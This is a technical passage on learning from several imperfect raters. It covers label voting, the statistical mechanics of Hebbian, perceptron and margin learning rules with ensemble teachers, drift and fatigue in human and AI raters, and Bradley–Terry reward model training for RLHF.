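This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that using every label is better. But their theory also predicts that voting can do better when the model of the raters is wrong, which plausibly explains the result for a neural network trained on photographs. Wei and colleagues also found that voting tended to do better on two tasks that, like preference data, have only two possible labels. They suggest that voting removes errors more effectively in such tasks.

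Both comparisons keep the images fixed, but the two collections also allow a rough comparison at the same total number of labels. Three labels on each of CIFAR-10N's 50,000 images make 150,000 labels, and the classifier trained on their majority votes was 89.5% accurate. Fifteen labels on each of CIFAR-10H's 10,000 images make the same total, and the accuracy was 81.4%. The larger set of images gave an accuracy eight points higher, although its labels contained about twice as many mistakes. The raters and conditions differed, so this is not a controlled test. Within CIFAR-10H, going from 5 to 49 labels per image raised the accuracy of majority-vote training by only one point.

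*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares ways to distribute a fixed number of labels when training a search model to find passages that answer a query: one relevant passage for every query, two for half of the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The more passages per query, the worse the model became at putting a relevant result near the top. This supports broad coverage in general, but it is weaker evidence on how many raters to use, because labels on different passages are not repeated opinions about the same passage.

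For preference data, the evidence is less direct. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which the chosen answer is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons with a smaller N when labels are cheap, as when an AI judge supplies them. The advice for scarce labels is not evidence for using several raters per comparison, because a larger N makes each comparison more informative by adding candidates, whereas another rater judges the same pair again.

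The linear model assumes that new labels are as accurate as the old ones and that their errors are independent. The 12 million unchecked comparisons that did so little for Skywork-Reward-V2 probably meet neither assumption, so that result need not contradict the case for more examples. Liu and colleagues estimate that each comparison their annotators checked cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. That money paid for care and better information, which can correct mistakes that several hurried raters would all make. Neither project tests whether a fixed budget is better spent on more raters per pair or on more pairs.

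Repeated labels are more clearly useful when a developer wants to know how opinions are distributed. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), Kohli trained models on sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people, using 3 to 100 of those labels per pair. About 10 labels per pair gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in predicting the mix of answers. Predicting which pairs people would disagree about took 20 to 50 labels per pair.

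The same distinction applies to test data. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes two comments that most raters put in the same category, although opinion on one is much more divided. The Decoder reports that Google's researchers found it best to use many items with a few raters each when measuring agreement with the majority, and fewer items with many more raters when measuring the spread of opinion. A developer who mainly needs to know which answer most raters prefer can therefore collect one label for most comparisons and ask several raters about a small sample, which is enough to estimate how similar the raters are.

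## Supervisors who only say yes or no

The teachers so far have given graded labels, numbers that show both the direction and the strength of their judgment. Raters usually just accept or reject an answer, or pick the better of two. To model this, let teacher k report only the sign of B_k·x, as +1 or −1, and let the true teacher and the student answer in the same way.

This change alone does not remove the threshold at η = 1. Suppose the student keeps its old update rule and treats +1 and −1 as ordinary numbers. The same calculation as before gives a final squared length of

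l² = [η + (4/π)(1 − η)(1 − D)] / (2 − η)

Disagreement D is still multiplied by 1 − η, so it still helps when the step size η is below 1 and hurts when η is above 1. But two older rules for yes-or-no labels have no such threshold. The Hebbian rule learns from every label, and adding teachers helps at any step size. The perceptron rule learns only from labels that contradict the student's answer, and adding teachers brings no lasting benefit at any step size.

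### Error as an angle

A perceptron that answers yes or no divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to its arrow. Two perceptrons disagree only on inputs that fall between their boundaries. If the angle between their arrows is φ, those inputs fill two wedges of angle φ out of a full circle of 2π, a share of φ/π. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, obtain the same result by integration:

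error = arccos(R_J)/π

The length of the student's weight vector no longer matters, because doubling every weight changes none of the student's answers. A teacher with an accuracy of 0.7 is wrong on 25.3% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The formula also lets us calculate how similar two teachers are from how often they disagree. Two teachers with q = 0.49 disagree on 33.7% of inputs. The people in Tamber and colleagues' privacy comparisons disagreed on 21.9% of pairs, which would correspond to a similarity of about 0.77 if each applied a fixed rule of this kind.

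### Learning from every label

The Hebbian rule takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. The student adds each input to its weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1:

new J = J + η y_k x

Here y_k is the label from teacher k. The student's own answer plays no part, so its weights are simply its starting weights plus a running total of everything the teachers have said. After t examples per weight, the overlap with the truth and the squared length are

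r = √(2/π) η R_B t

l² = (2/π) η² [q + (1 − q)/K] t² + η² t + 1

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average size of a standard Gaussian variable. In the second line, the first term comes from the average teacher, the second from the random content of the inputs, and the third from the starting weights. The first grows as t² and eventually dwarfs the others. Dividing r by l then gives the final cosine:

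R_J = R_B / √(q + (1 − q)/K)

This is the cosine between the truth and the average teacher. The table shows the resulting error for teachers with R_B = 0.7:

| Number of teachers | Error at q = 0.49 | Error at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 21.4% |

With unlimited independent teachers, the error falls to zero, whereas the linear student's answers stayed 30% too small. Errors that the teachers share remain here too.

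The step size does not affect the Hebbian student's final result. It matters only at the start, when a larger step makes the random initial weights insignificant sooner. A large step does no harm later because the student's weight vector keeps getting longer while each update stays the same size. Relative to the vector's length, the updates automatically shrink roughly as 1/t, which is the schedule that averages labels best in the linear model.

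Learning is slow, however. At η = 1, a student of three independent teachers needs about 5.5 labels per weight to match one of them. After 100 labels per weight, its error is 17.6%, still above the 16.9% it eventually reaches.

In *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada checked these formulas by simulating students with 2,000 weights each, whose teachers took turns. They used 10,000 random inputs for each measurement of a student's error, and the results matched the theory.

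There is also a more general reason to expect the Hebbian rule to withstand bad labels. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, study labels that flip at random with the same probability on every example. They start from a discouraging theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio. For a large family of standard training losses, including the logistic loss, there are data on which any rate of flipping, however low, can reduce a linear classifier to guessing. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that one convex loss escapes the problem in a strong sense, and that no other does, apart from rescaled and shifted versions of it. For a label y and an output v, it is

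loss = 1 − y v

A gradient step on this loss is the Hebbian update. The loss penalizes a confident wrong answer heavily but rewards an equally confident right answer by the same amount, so random flips of the yes or no labels shrink the differences in loss between classifiers without changing their ranking.

The theorem guarantees that flips do not change which student the rule favours, but that student may not be a good one. The formulas above depend on the inputs having no preferred direction. If one component of the input varies twice as much as the others, the Hebbian student gives that component four times the correct weight, however many labels or teachers there are.

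### Learning only from mistakes

The perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, makes the same update but skips it whenever the student's answer already agrees with the label. It can also be written as

new J = J + (η/2)(y_k − student's answer) x

The bracket is zero when the two agree and ±2 when they do not. This looks like the linear rule with both numbers rounded to +1 or −1, but the rounding changes the outcome. The overlap with the truth now obeys

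dr/dt = (η/√(2π)) (R_B − R_J)

In the linear model, the corresponding bracket was R_B − r, so the student's direction could improve as its length decreased. Here the bracket contains the cosine instead, so the overlap stops changing only when R_J equals R_B. A student that reaches a steady state is therefore exactly as accurate as one of its teachers, whatever the values of K, q and η.

Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada could not solve the full perceptron equations by hand, so they solved them numerically and again ran simulations. With R_B = 0.7, all the students ended with the same error, regardless of the number of teachers, their similarity or the step size.

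Hirama and Hukushima (2008), in *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, found the same with a different kind of teacher. Their teachers had first learned from a true rule too complicated for them to represent, which left them with an accuracy of about 0.76 and a similarity of about 0.91. After the researchers froze these teachers, a perceptron student ended with a cosine of R_B for any number of teachers and any step size. A Hebbian student did better than its teachers when it had two or more. But by the formula above, even an unlimited number could raise its cosine only to 0.80, because these teachers shared most of their errors.

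A single inconsistent teacher causes the same problem. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima, in *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*, analysed a teacher who knows the true rule but gives the wrong label at random on a fraction λ of examples. For small λ, the perceptron student's cosine with the true rule stops at 1 − 2λ. If 1% of labels are wrong, the student ends up wrong on 6.4% of inputs, over six times its teacher's error rate. A Hebbian student of the same teacher still approaches zero error.

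Even with a perfect teacher, a student learns more slowly if it skips the labels it already agrees with, though its error still falls toward zero. Mace and Coolen show that with a constant step, the error falls as t^(−1/2) for the Hebbian student, which uses every label, and as t^(−1/3) for the perceptron student, which skips those it agrees with. Their formulas give errors of 4.0% and 6.0%, respectively, after 100 labels per weight.

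### Why a smaller step does not help in the end

A smaller step reduces the noise in a linear student's weights, but not in the perceptron student's, because those weights shrink along with the step.

Only teachers who disagree with the student can move its output. Suppose that on some input 70% of the teachers say yes and 30% say no. If the student's output is positive (yes), the 30% push it down towards zero, and if it is negative (no), the 70% push it up towards zero. Either way, the corrections shrink the output, so inputs that divide the teachers keep making the student's weights smaller.

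The student's weights stop shrinking when the random effect of the updates adds as much length as is being lost. With three independent teachers of accuracy 0.7, this happens at a length of 1.00η, and with ten at 0.87η. Training with a tenth of the step size therefore leaves the weights a tenth as long, so each correction still turns them through the same angle. In both cases, the student ends at the same angle from the average teacher as the individual teachers are. The perceptron student does this at every step size, whereas Miyoshi and Okada's linear student did so only at η = 1.

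Having several teachers does help while the student is still shrinking. As long as the student is long compared with its step, each correction turns it only a little, so the labels average out and it moves towards the average teacher. When the step is small, the student's error in the researchers' curves therefore dips below the teachers' error before rising again. The dip is deeper with more teachers, less similar teachers and smaller steps.

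In numerical solutions of their equations for independent teachers with R_B = 0.7 and η = 0.2, the error falls to about 22% near t = 24 with three teachers and to about 20% near t = 21 with ten. With ten teachers and η = 0.05, it falls to about 15%, but only at around t = 80. In all three cases, the error then drifts back up to 25.3%.

To keep the benefit, a developer has to stop training in time. Hirama and Hukushima count the lack of a procedure for this as a drawback of their model. When the teachers are fixed simple perceptrons, the equations suggest one. The student's cosine with the truth and its average cosine with the teachers start at zero and stay in a fixed ratio throughout training, so they peak at the same time. A developer can therefore track how often the labels differ from the student's answers and stop when that rate is lowest, without knowing the true answers. In the example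 with ten teachers and η = 0.2, the rate falls to about 28% and climbs back to 32%. The difference is small, but the minimum is broad, so the timing does not need to be exact.

### Learning from agreement again

Hara and Miyoshi attribute the perceptron rule's failure to the labels it discards. A student can average its teachers' opinions only if it uses all of them, but under this rule it ignores every teacher who already agrees with it. In the example where 70% of teachers say yes, a student that correctly says yes learns only from the 30% who say no.

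Their remedy is to make the student keep learning from agreement until its answer is sufficiently clear. The student updates whenever

y_k (J·x) < κ

The left side is positive when the student agrees with the label, and it grows with the strength of the student's output. The number κ is the margin. At κ = 0, this is the perceptron rule. As κ grows, the student skips fewer labels. With an unlimited margin, it learns from every label, and this is the Hebbian rule.

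Before the margin rule was used with several teachers, Hara and Okada studied it with one perfect teacher in *On-line Learning through Simple Perceptron Learning with a Margin*. Early in training, the student with a margin had a lower error than students using either of the two older rules, though Hara and Okada had expected results somewhere between the two. In the long run, it improved only as fast as a perceptron student.

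With several imperfect teachers, the benefit is lasting. The equation for the overlap becomes

dr/dt = η (a R_B − b R_J)

where a and b depend on the margin and on the student's current state. The term with a is the pull of the teachers' labels, and the term with b holds the student back. At κ = 0 the two coefficients are equal, which gives the perceptron result. Any positive margin makes a larger than b, so the final cosine, (a/b)R_B, is higher than that of a single teacher. It can rise as far as the Hebbian value and no further.

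Hara and Miyoshi tested the rule with up to eight teachers, using R_B = 0.8 and q = 0.6. Without a margin, the number of teachers had no lasting effect. With a margin, the student benefited from having several teachers, and the benefit grew with κ. These teachers were a favourable group because their errors cancel faster than independent errors would, since q is slightly below R_B² = 0.64.

The final error depends on the margin only through its ratio to the step size. One update changes the student's output on the current input by exactly η, so the ratio κ/η is the number of updates it takes to move an output from zero to the edge of the margin. For eight of these teachers, the equations give:

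| Margin κ | Final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (perceptron rule) | 20.5% |
| η | 13% |
| 5η | 8% |
| 25η | 5% |
| Unlimited (Hebbian rule) | 4.0% |

A margin equal to one update already achieves nearly half the possible gain. With a fixed margin, a smaller step now lowers the final error, as in the linear model, because the margin keeps the student from shrinking along with the step.

The margin rule is gradient descent on the hinge loss, which engineers use to train support vector machines. The logistic loss behaves like a smoothed version of the hinge loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues recommend the hinge loss without its cut-off, and they show that a strong penalty on large weights makes most standard losses behave nearly like the one they recommend. The penalty keeps the student's outputs small, so almost every example stays inside the margin.

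Two methods from the linear model can also help the perceptron rule without a margin. The first is to reduce the step over time, but the step has to fall relative to the student's length. If it falls as 1/t, the student keeps shrinking until it is again about as short as the step. Inoue and colleagues set the step proportional to the student's length divided by t. They tested this on a student whose teacher followed a rule too complicated for the student to match. For the milder forms of that rule, the student's error approached the lowest any simple perceptron could reach. With several teachers, the overlap equations predict that the same schedule takes the student to the average teacher.

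The second is to average the student's weights over time. The perceptron student keeps moving around the direction of the average teacher, so a long enough average recovers that direction. For three independent teachers with R_B = 0.7, averaging lowers the error from 25.3% to 16.9%. Miyoshi and Okada used the perceptron rule when they averaged two copies of a student trained on yes-or-no answers, and they advised taking the smallest step that the available training time allows.

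The table compares the four rules when the student uses its latest weights and a constant step:

| Rule | Which labels change the student | Do several teachers help in the end? | Does the step size affect the final error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All, in proportion to the error | Yes below η = 1, no at 1, and they do harm above it | Yes |
| Hebbian | All, equally | Yes, at any step size | No |
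| Perceptron | Only those that contradict the student | No, only for a time | No |
| Margin | Those that contradict it or that it meets too weakly | Yes, and more so with a wider margin | Yes, through κ/η |

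## Supervisors who keep changing

The teachers so far have had fixed weights, but a real supervisor's judgement can shift while she works. If she makes different mistakes on Monday and on Friday, a student who averages her feedback over the week may get some of the benefit of having several supervisors. In the linear model, one changing teacher can replace a panel if its errors scatter around the truth and change faster than the student learns. Human and AI raters mostly seem to fail the first condition, because much of their error stays the same from one occasion to the next.

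### A teacher who is still learning

In *Analysis of on-line learning*, Miyoshi and Okada study a student taught by a single "moving teacher", which is itself learning from a true teacher. All three are linear perceptrons with random noise on their outputs. On each example, the moving teacher adjusts towards the true teacher's answer with step size η_B. The student receives only the moving teacher's answer and adjusts towards it with step size η.

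The moving teacher never settles, because it keeps learning from noisy answers with a constant step size. Its squared distance from the truth levels off at η_B/(2 − η_B) times the variance of the noise, the same factor as for the student of several fixed teachers. In Miyoshi and Okada's example, η_B is 1 and the noise has a total variance of 0.5, so the squared distance is 0.5 and the teacher's cosine with the truth is 0.82. The direction of the error keeps changing, so the teacher moves around the truth at a constant distance.

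Any particular error fades as e^(−η_B t). By t = 5, less than 1% of it is left, and the teacher's mistakes are almost unrelated to its earlier ones. A student who learns slowly therefore averages, in effect, over a long series of different teachers. Their average matches the true teacher in both length and direction, whereas the average of many fixed teachers with R_B = 0.7 gave answers 30% too small.

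Miyoshi and Okada report that the student ends with a smaller error than its teacher when η is below 0.58, and with a more accurate direction when η is below 0.70. (Their equations give 0.59 and 0.67.) The thresholds differ because the student's outputs are noisier than the teacher's in this example, which raises the student's error but doesn't affect its direction. As η approaches zero, the student recovers the true teacher's weights.

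At η = 0.3, the student's error falls below its teacher's at t = 4.4, and its direction becomes closer to the truth than the teacher's at t = 5.2. Its cosine with the truth eventually reaches 0.94. At η = 1.2, the student never catches up, and its cosine ends at 0.58. Simulations with 1,000 weights matched these curves. At first, the student turns slightly away from its teacher, because it copies each of the teacher's answers, noise included, just as the teacher is correcting that answer.

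If only the true teacher's answers are noisy, both thresholds are exactly 1, whatever the moving teacher's step size. This is the same threshold as for several fixed teachers. How much the student gains below it depends on how fast the teacher changes. When both step sizes are small, the student's error is approximately this fraction of its teacher's:

η / (η + η_B)

For a student with η = 0.1, the exact figures are 5% if the teacher's step size is 1, 50% if it is also 0.1, and 91% if it is 0.01. A teacher that changes slowly is hardly better than a fixed one, because the student has time to learn each mistake before it changes.

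The teacher could get the same improvement by averaging its own weights over time. Either way, the improvement depends on the teacher's continued access to the true answers, which correct its errors. Without them, a changing teacher could drift in any direction, and there would be no reason to expect its average to be right.

### When the teachers cannot represent the truth

A teacher can also keep circling because the true rule is too complicated for it to learn. In the model by Hirama and Hukushima, the true rule gives a yes when A·x is above 0.5 or between −0.5 and 0, and a no otherwise. The teachers are simple perceptrons, which have only one boundary between yes and no, so they always make some mistakes. They learn by the perceptron rule, which adjusts them after every mistake, and therefore they keep moving.

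The teachers' similarity is 0.91. If their errors were independent, their accuracy of 0.76 would give a similarity of only 0.76², or about 0.58. They are so alike because they all learn from the same examples and so receive similar corrections. By the formula for the effective number, even an unlimited panel of them is equivalent to only about 1.3 independent teachers.

Hirama and Hukushima compared students of frozen teachers with students of teachers who kept learning:

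| Student's rule | Frozen teachers | Teachers who keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian (learns from every label) | Cosine with the truth rises to 0.80 at most, with unlimited teachers | Cosine approaches 1, even with one teacher |
| Perceptron (learns from contradictions) | Cosine ends at 0.76, after a temporary peak if the step is small and the panel large | Cosine ends at 0.76, after a higher peak, even with one teacher |

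With the perceptron rule and a small step, a student trained by one moving teacher reached a lower minimum error than a student trained by infinitely many frozen teachers. This is because a moving teacher makes few of the same errors at widely separated times. Two snapshots of it taken far enough apart have a similarity of about 0.58, the same as two independent teachers. Adding more moving teachers made little difference.

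However, the student's error reaches its minimum during training and then rises. A perceptron aligned exactly with A is wrong whenever A·x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens on 38.3% of inputs. Tilting it slightly away from A reduces the error, and Hirama and Hukushima's formula gives a minimum of 28.6% when the cosine between the two is about 0.91. The Hebbian student of a moving teacher reaches that minimum but ends at 38.3%, well above its teacher's own error of 30.9%. The perceptron student stays near the minimum for longer, then returns to 30.9%.

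Hirama and Hukushima had no rule for stopping training when the student's answers are most accurate. Stopping when the labels disagree with the student least often works for fixed perceptron teachers. It doesn't work here because it finds the point where the student's direction is closest to the truth, which in this setting is not where its answers are most accurate.

### Repeated judgements by one person

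People's repeated judgements vary, but they don't centre on the truth. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions in which visitors to a Dutch casino chain estimated how many objects a container held. Many visitors guessed more than once. The researchers divide each error into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias, and momentary noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the personal biases.

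Ten guesses from one person were less accurate on average than one guess from each of two people. Even unlimited guesses from one person would have been only as accurate as single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of that benefit came from players improving with practice, and without that improvement the range was about 1.5 to 1.6. The adjusted range implies that personal biases varied about twice as much as momentary noise.

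Averaging a player's guesses helped more when the player waited longer between them. The correlation between a player's first two guesses fell from over 0.8 when they came together to about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. For players who typically left more than six days between guesses, averaging an unlimited number of their own guesses would have been as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.9 to 2.5 people. The players chose their own timing, so the delay may not explain all of this. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a preregistered experiment with general-knowledge questions in which the average of a person's two guesses was also more accurate than either guess alone, whether the second came immediately or three weeks later.

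Unlike Miyoshi and Okada's teacher, which learns from the true answers, the casino's players got no feedback to correct their guesses. Averaging hundreds of thousands of guesses did not remove their shared bias. The geometric mean was 19% too low in the first year, 32% too low in the second and 86% too high in the third.

Feedback makes people more accurate, but it can remove the variation that makes averaging useful. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, asked people to estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer every time. Averaging one person's answers no longer helped, while averaging across people still did. Training a rater well may therefore improve their supervision while making their repeated judgments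 a poorer substitute for a panel.

These tasks have a right answer, but preferences show a similar mixture of stability and noise. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their description still held, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Seeing their old words may have encouraged people to endorse them, but the result gives no sign of a large change in preferences.

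Individual choices were much less steady. When the same people rated and ranked four models in one sitting, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. In the repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again after three days in 73.9% of comparisons where their first preference had been strong, but in only 58.6% where it had been slight. Such variation averages out over many comparisons, leaving the rater's stable preferences, including any stable mistakes.

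### Repeated judgements by one AI model

An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same question, because its output normally involves random sampling. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge the same pairs of conversations three times each. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the pairs. In a separate test, where models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, taking the majority verdict from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

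Newer judges appear more consistent. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Gemma 4 scored the same discussion messages three times, and its total scores for each participant correlated at 0.93 between runs. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports a harder test that reversed the order of the two research proposals being compared. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%.

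The more consistent a judge is, the less a developer gains by running it again. Its remaining errors are mostly the same on every run, and other models may well share them.

### Drift in one rater and drift in all of them

A rater's standard can also move in one direction for hours or weeks. In the linear model, slow changes are harder to average out than fast ones. Developers who store their labels and shuffle them before training largely avoid this problem, because the student trains on a mix of early and late judgements. But shuffling does not change the average judgement, so it helps only if the drift goes in different directions at different times or in different raters.

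Some measured drift is specific to individual supervisors. In CIFAR-10H, the image collection with about 50 labels per picture, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Some had also failed attention checks, but others passed them and declined more gradually. Their accuracy rose and fell at different times, so other annotators' labels could often correct their mistakes.

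*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. The students' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were paying less attention. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of fatigue.

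The falling agreement shows that the students drifted apart. If all three had become harsher by the same amount, their agreement could have stayed at 0.92.

Hidden repeats can miss drift too, if there are few of them. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times, and their few changes showed no clear direction. But one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Because the items came in random order, the researchers could attribute the rise to the annotator rather than to the papers.

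The best evidence that ratings shift across a whole group comes from a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to AI models that varied in how much they behaved like a friend, and asked for ratings after each conversation. At first, people rated the friendlier models 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness showed no comparable change.

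A developer who collected only first impressions would have trained for the larger difference. With ten times as many new raters, the developer would have measured those 11 points more precisely but still not learned that the advantage would shrink. The raters scored whole conversations rather than choosing between two answers, but preference data usually come from similarly short encounters.

There is much less evidence about fatigue or distress among the people who rate answers for RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such effects but report no measurements of them. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that this state changes the probability of preferring one kind of answer by δ. The average probability is then

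p = p₀ + f δ

where p₀ is the probability without the change. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points, however many raters there are. For two otherwise equal answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this average gives one of them a lead of 0.12. Shifts that are independent and go equally often in both directions average out instead.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average would be only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. The 3-point shift would remain even if the raters were independent. All these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this within-group correlation among RLHF raters.

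They specifically hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence is mainly reports of strain among content moderators, whose work may differ from comparing answers. They propose testing the hypothesis by tracking preferences within sessions and over calendar time, and by checking for jumps when a company changes its instructions. Preferences that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions would count against it.

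A developer could also have the raters judge the same set of comparisons at regular intervals. A change in their average verdict would reveal a shared drift even if the raters still agreed with one another, but it would not show whether the earlier or later judgements were better. If the company has deliberately changed its instructions, the later judgements may be the ones it wants, and averaging them with the old labels would only delay the change.

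## What changes when the student is a reward model

A reward model scores single answers, but its training data contain only choices between two answers. The usual update for such data resembles the Hebbian rule early in training and the perceptron rule later. In an idealised version of this training, using several raters never produces a worse reward model than using one, but a large step size removes most of the benefit the extra raters could provide.

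### The Bradley–Terry update

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the numbers that a network computes from the text. The reward difference between answers a and b is then J·x, where x is the difference between their features. Each comparison supplies an input x and a label y, which is +1 if the rater preferred a and −1 if she preferred b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the student gives her choice a probability of σ(y J·x), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. The loss is

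loss = −log σ(y J·x)

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe this as the standard objective for reward models. One step of gradient descent on it gives

new J = J + η y [1 − σ(y J·x)] x

The bracket is the probability the student gave to the answer the rater did not choose. If the student gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.1 and the label has little effect.

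At the start of training, all rewards are close together, so the bracketed term is about ½ for every comparison. Every label then moves the student about equally, as under the Hebbian rule with half the step size. Once reward differences are large, the term is close to 0 for labels that agree with the student and close to 1 for labels that contradict it, as under the perceptron rule. With a reward difference of 5, the values are 0.007 and 0.993.

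Trained reward models reach this second range on at least some comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and tested it on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. It ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with reward differences that averaged 3.8 and reached as high as 20. At 3.8, a label that contradicts the model produces 98% of the full perceptron update.

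Their own method, which also uses how strongly each rater preferred her choice, made 282 errors, with an average difference of only 0.5. Some of that reduction may come from the scale of the rewards, because the method also stops them from growing very large.

### Which direction the student learns

If the features are Gaussian and the steps are small, averaging still cancels the raters' individual errors. This is an inference from Stein's lemma, a standard property of Gaussian variables, not an experimental finding.

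Suppose rater k prefers answer a whenever B_k·x is positive. Split x into a part along B_k and a part at right angles to it. For Gaussian features with equal variance these parts are independent, so her label carries no information about the second part, which averages to zero. What remains is

mean of y_k x = c_k B_k

If each feature difference has variance 1 and B_k has length 1, then c_k is 0.80 for a rater who always follows her own standard. Random mistakes lower c_k without changing the direction. A rater who gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time has c_k = 0.64. A rater whose mistakes fit a logistic curve with β = 1 follows her own standard about two-thirds of the time and has c_k = 0.41.

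A student trained with small steps settles where the average update is zero. By the same argument, the average product of its own predictions with x points along J. The two can only balance if J points in the direction of

p_1 c_1 B_1 + … + p_K c_K B_K

where p_k is rater k's share of the labels. The student therefore learns a weighted average of the raters' directions, and raters who are more consistent get more weight. Errors common to all raters remain. With three equally consistent, independent raters of accuracy 0.7, the student's error falls from 25.3% to 16.9%, as it does for the Hebbian student. If one rater is perfectly consistent and the other two follow the logistic curve with β = 1, the unequal weights raise it only to 17.7%.

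However, a consistent rater can be inaccurate. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so she gets the maximum weight.

The Bradley–Terry student also avoids the excess weight that the Hebbian student gives to features that vary a lot. This distortion affects the average product of the labels with x and the average product of the student's predictions with x in the same way, so it cancels when the two averages are equal. A student that stops training early, while its rewards are still close together, keeps some of the distortion.

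Real features are not exactly Gaussian. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) measured the final feature vectors that Llama-3.1-8B computes for short statements. The vectors all had nearly the same length, and their cosine similarity with their group's average was 0.96. Subtracting one answer's features from another's removes any part the two share, but the difference need not be Gaussian either.

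Without that assumption, a weaker result still holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the actual frequencies of choices. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

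The pooled choices of several raters may not fit any single set of rewards, even if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose one rater sees a reward difference of 4 between answers A and B and none between B and C, while another sees no difference between A and B and a difference of 4 between B and C. Together they choose A over B 74% of the time, B over C 74% and A over C 98%. Rewards that match the first two frequencies would predict only 89% for the third. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer asked about most often.

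### What replaces the threshold

With larger steps, the latest labels add noise to the student's weights. Putting the Bradley–Terry update into the kind of equations that Miyoshi and Okada used gives, for equally accurate raters who always follow their own standards,

dr/dt = (η/2) [0.80 R_B − G(l) R_J]

Here l is the standard deviation of the student's reward differences, and G(l) is the average of z tanh(lz/2) for a standard Gaussian variable z. A student that has stopped changing therefore has

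R_J = 0.80 R_B / G(l)

G(l) approaches 0.80 as l grows but never reaches it, so R_J is always above R_B. At any step size, the student ends up with a more accurate direction than its individual raters have. The linear model's harmful range above η = 1 does not occur here, because a single label can never change the Bradley–Terry student's reward difference by more than η, whereas the linear student's correction grows with its error.

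A large step still loses the benefit of the raters' disagreement. The last column of this table gives the final error of a student trained by three independent raters who take turns, each with R_B = 0.7. With one such rater, the error is 25.3% at any step size.

| Step size η | Share of the error removed on an undecided comparison | Final error with three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Near 0 | 16.9% |
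| 0.1 | 2.5% | 17.2% |
| 1 | 24% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 64% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 99% | 24.7% |

The student keeps three-quarters of the possible gain at η = 1 but less than a tenth at η = 10. Its rewards also spread out, with l rising from 2.4 for very small steps to about 9. As a result, it predicts most comparisons with near certainty and learns nearly as a perceptron student does.

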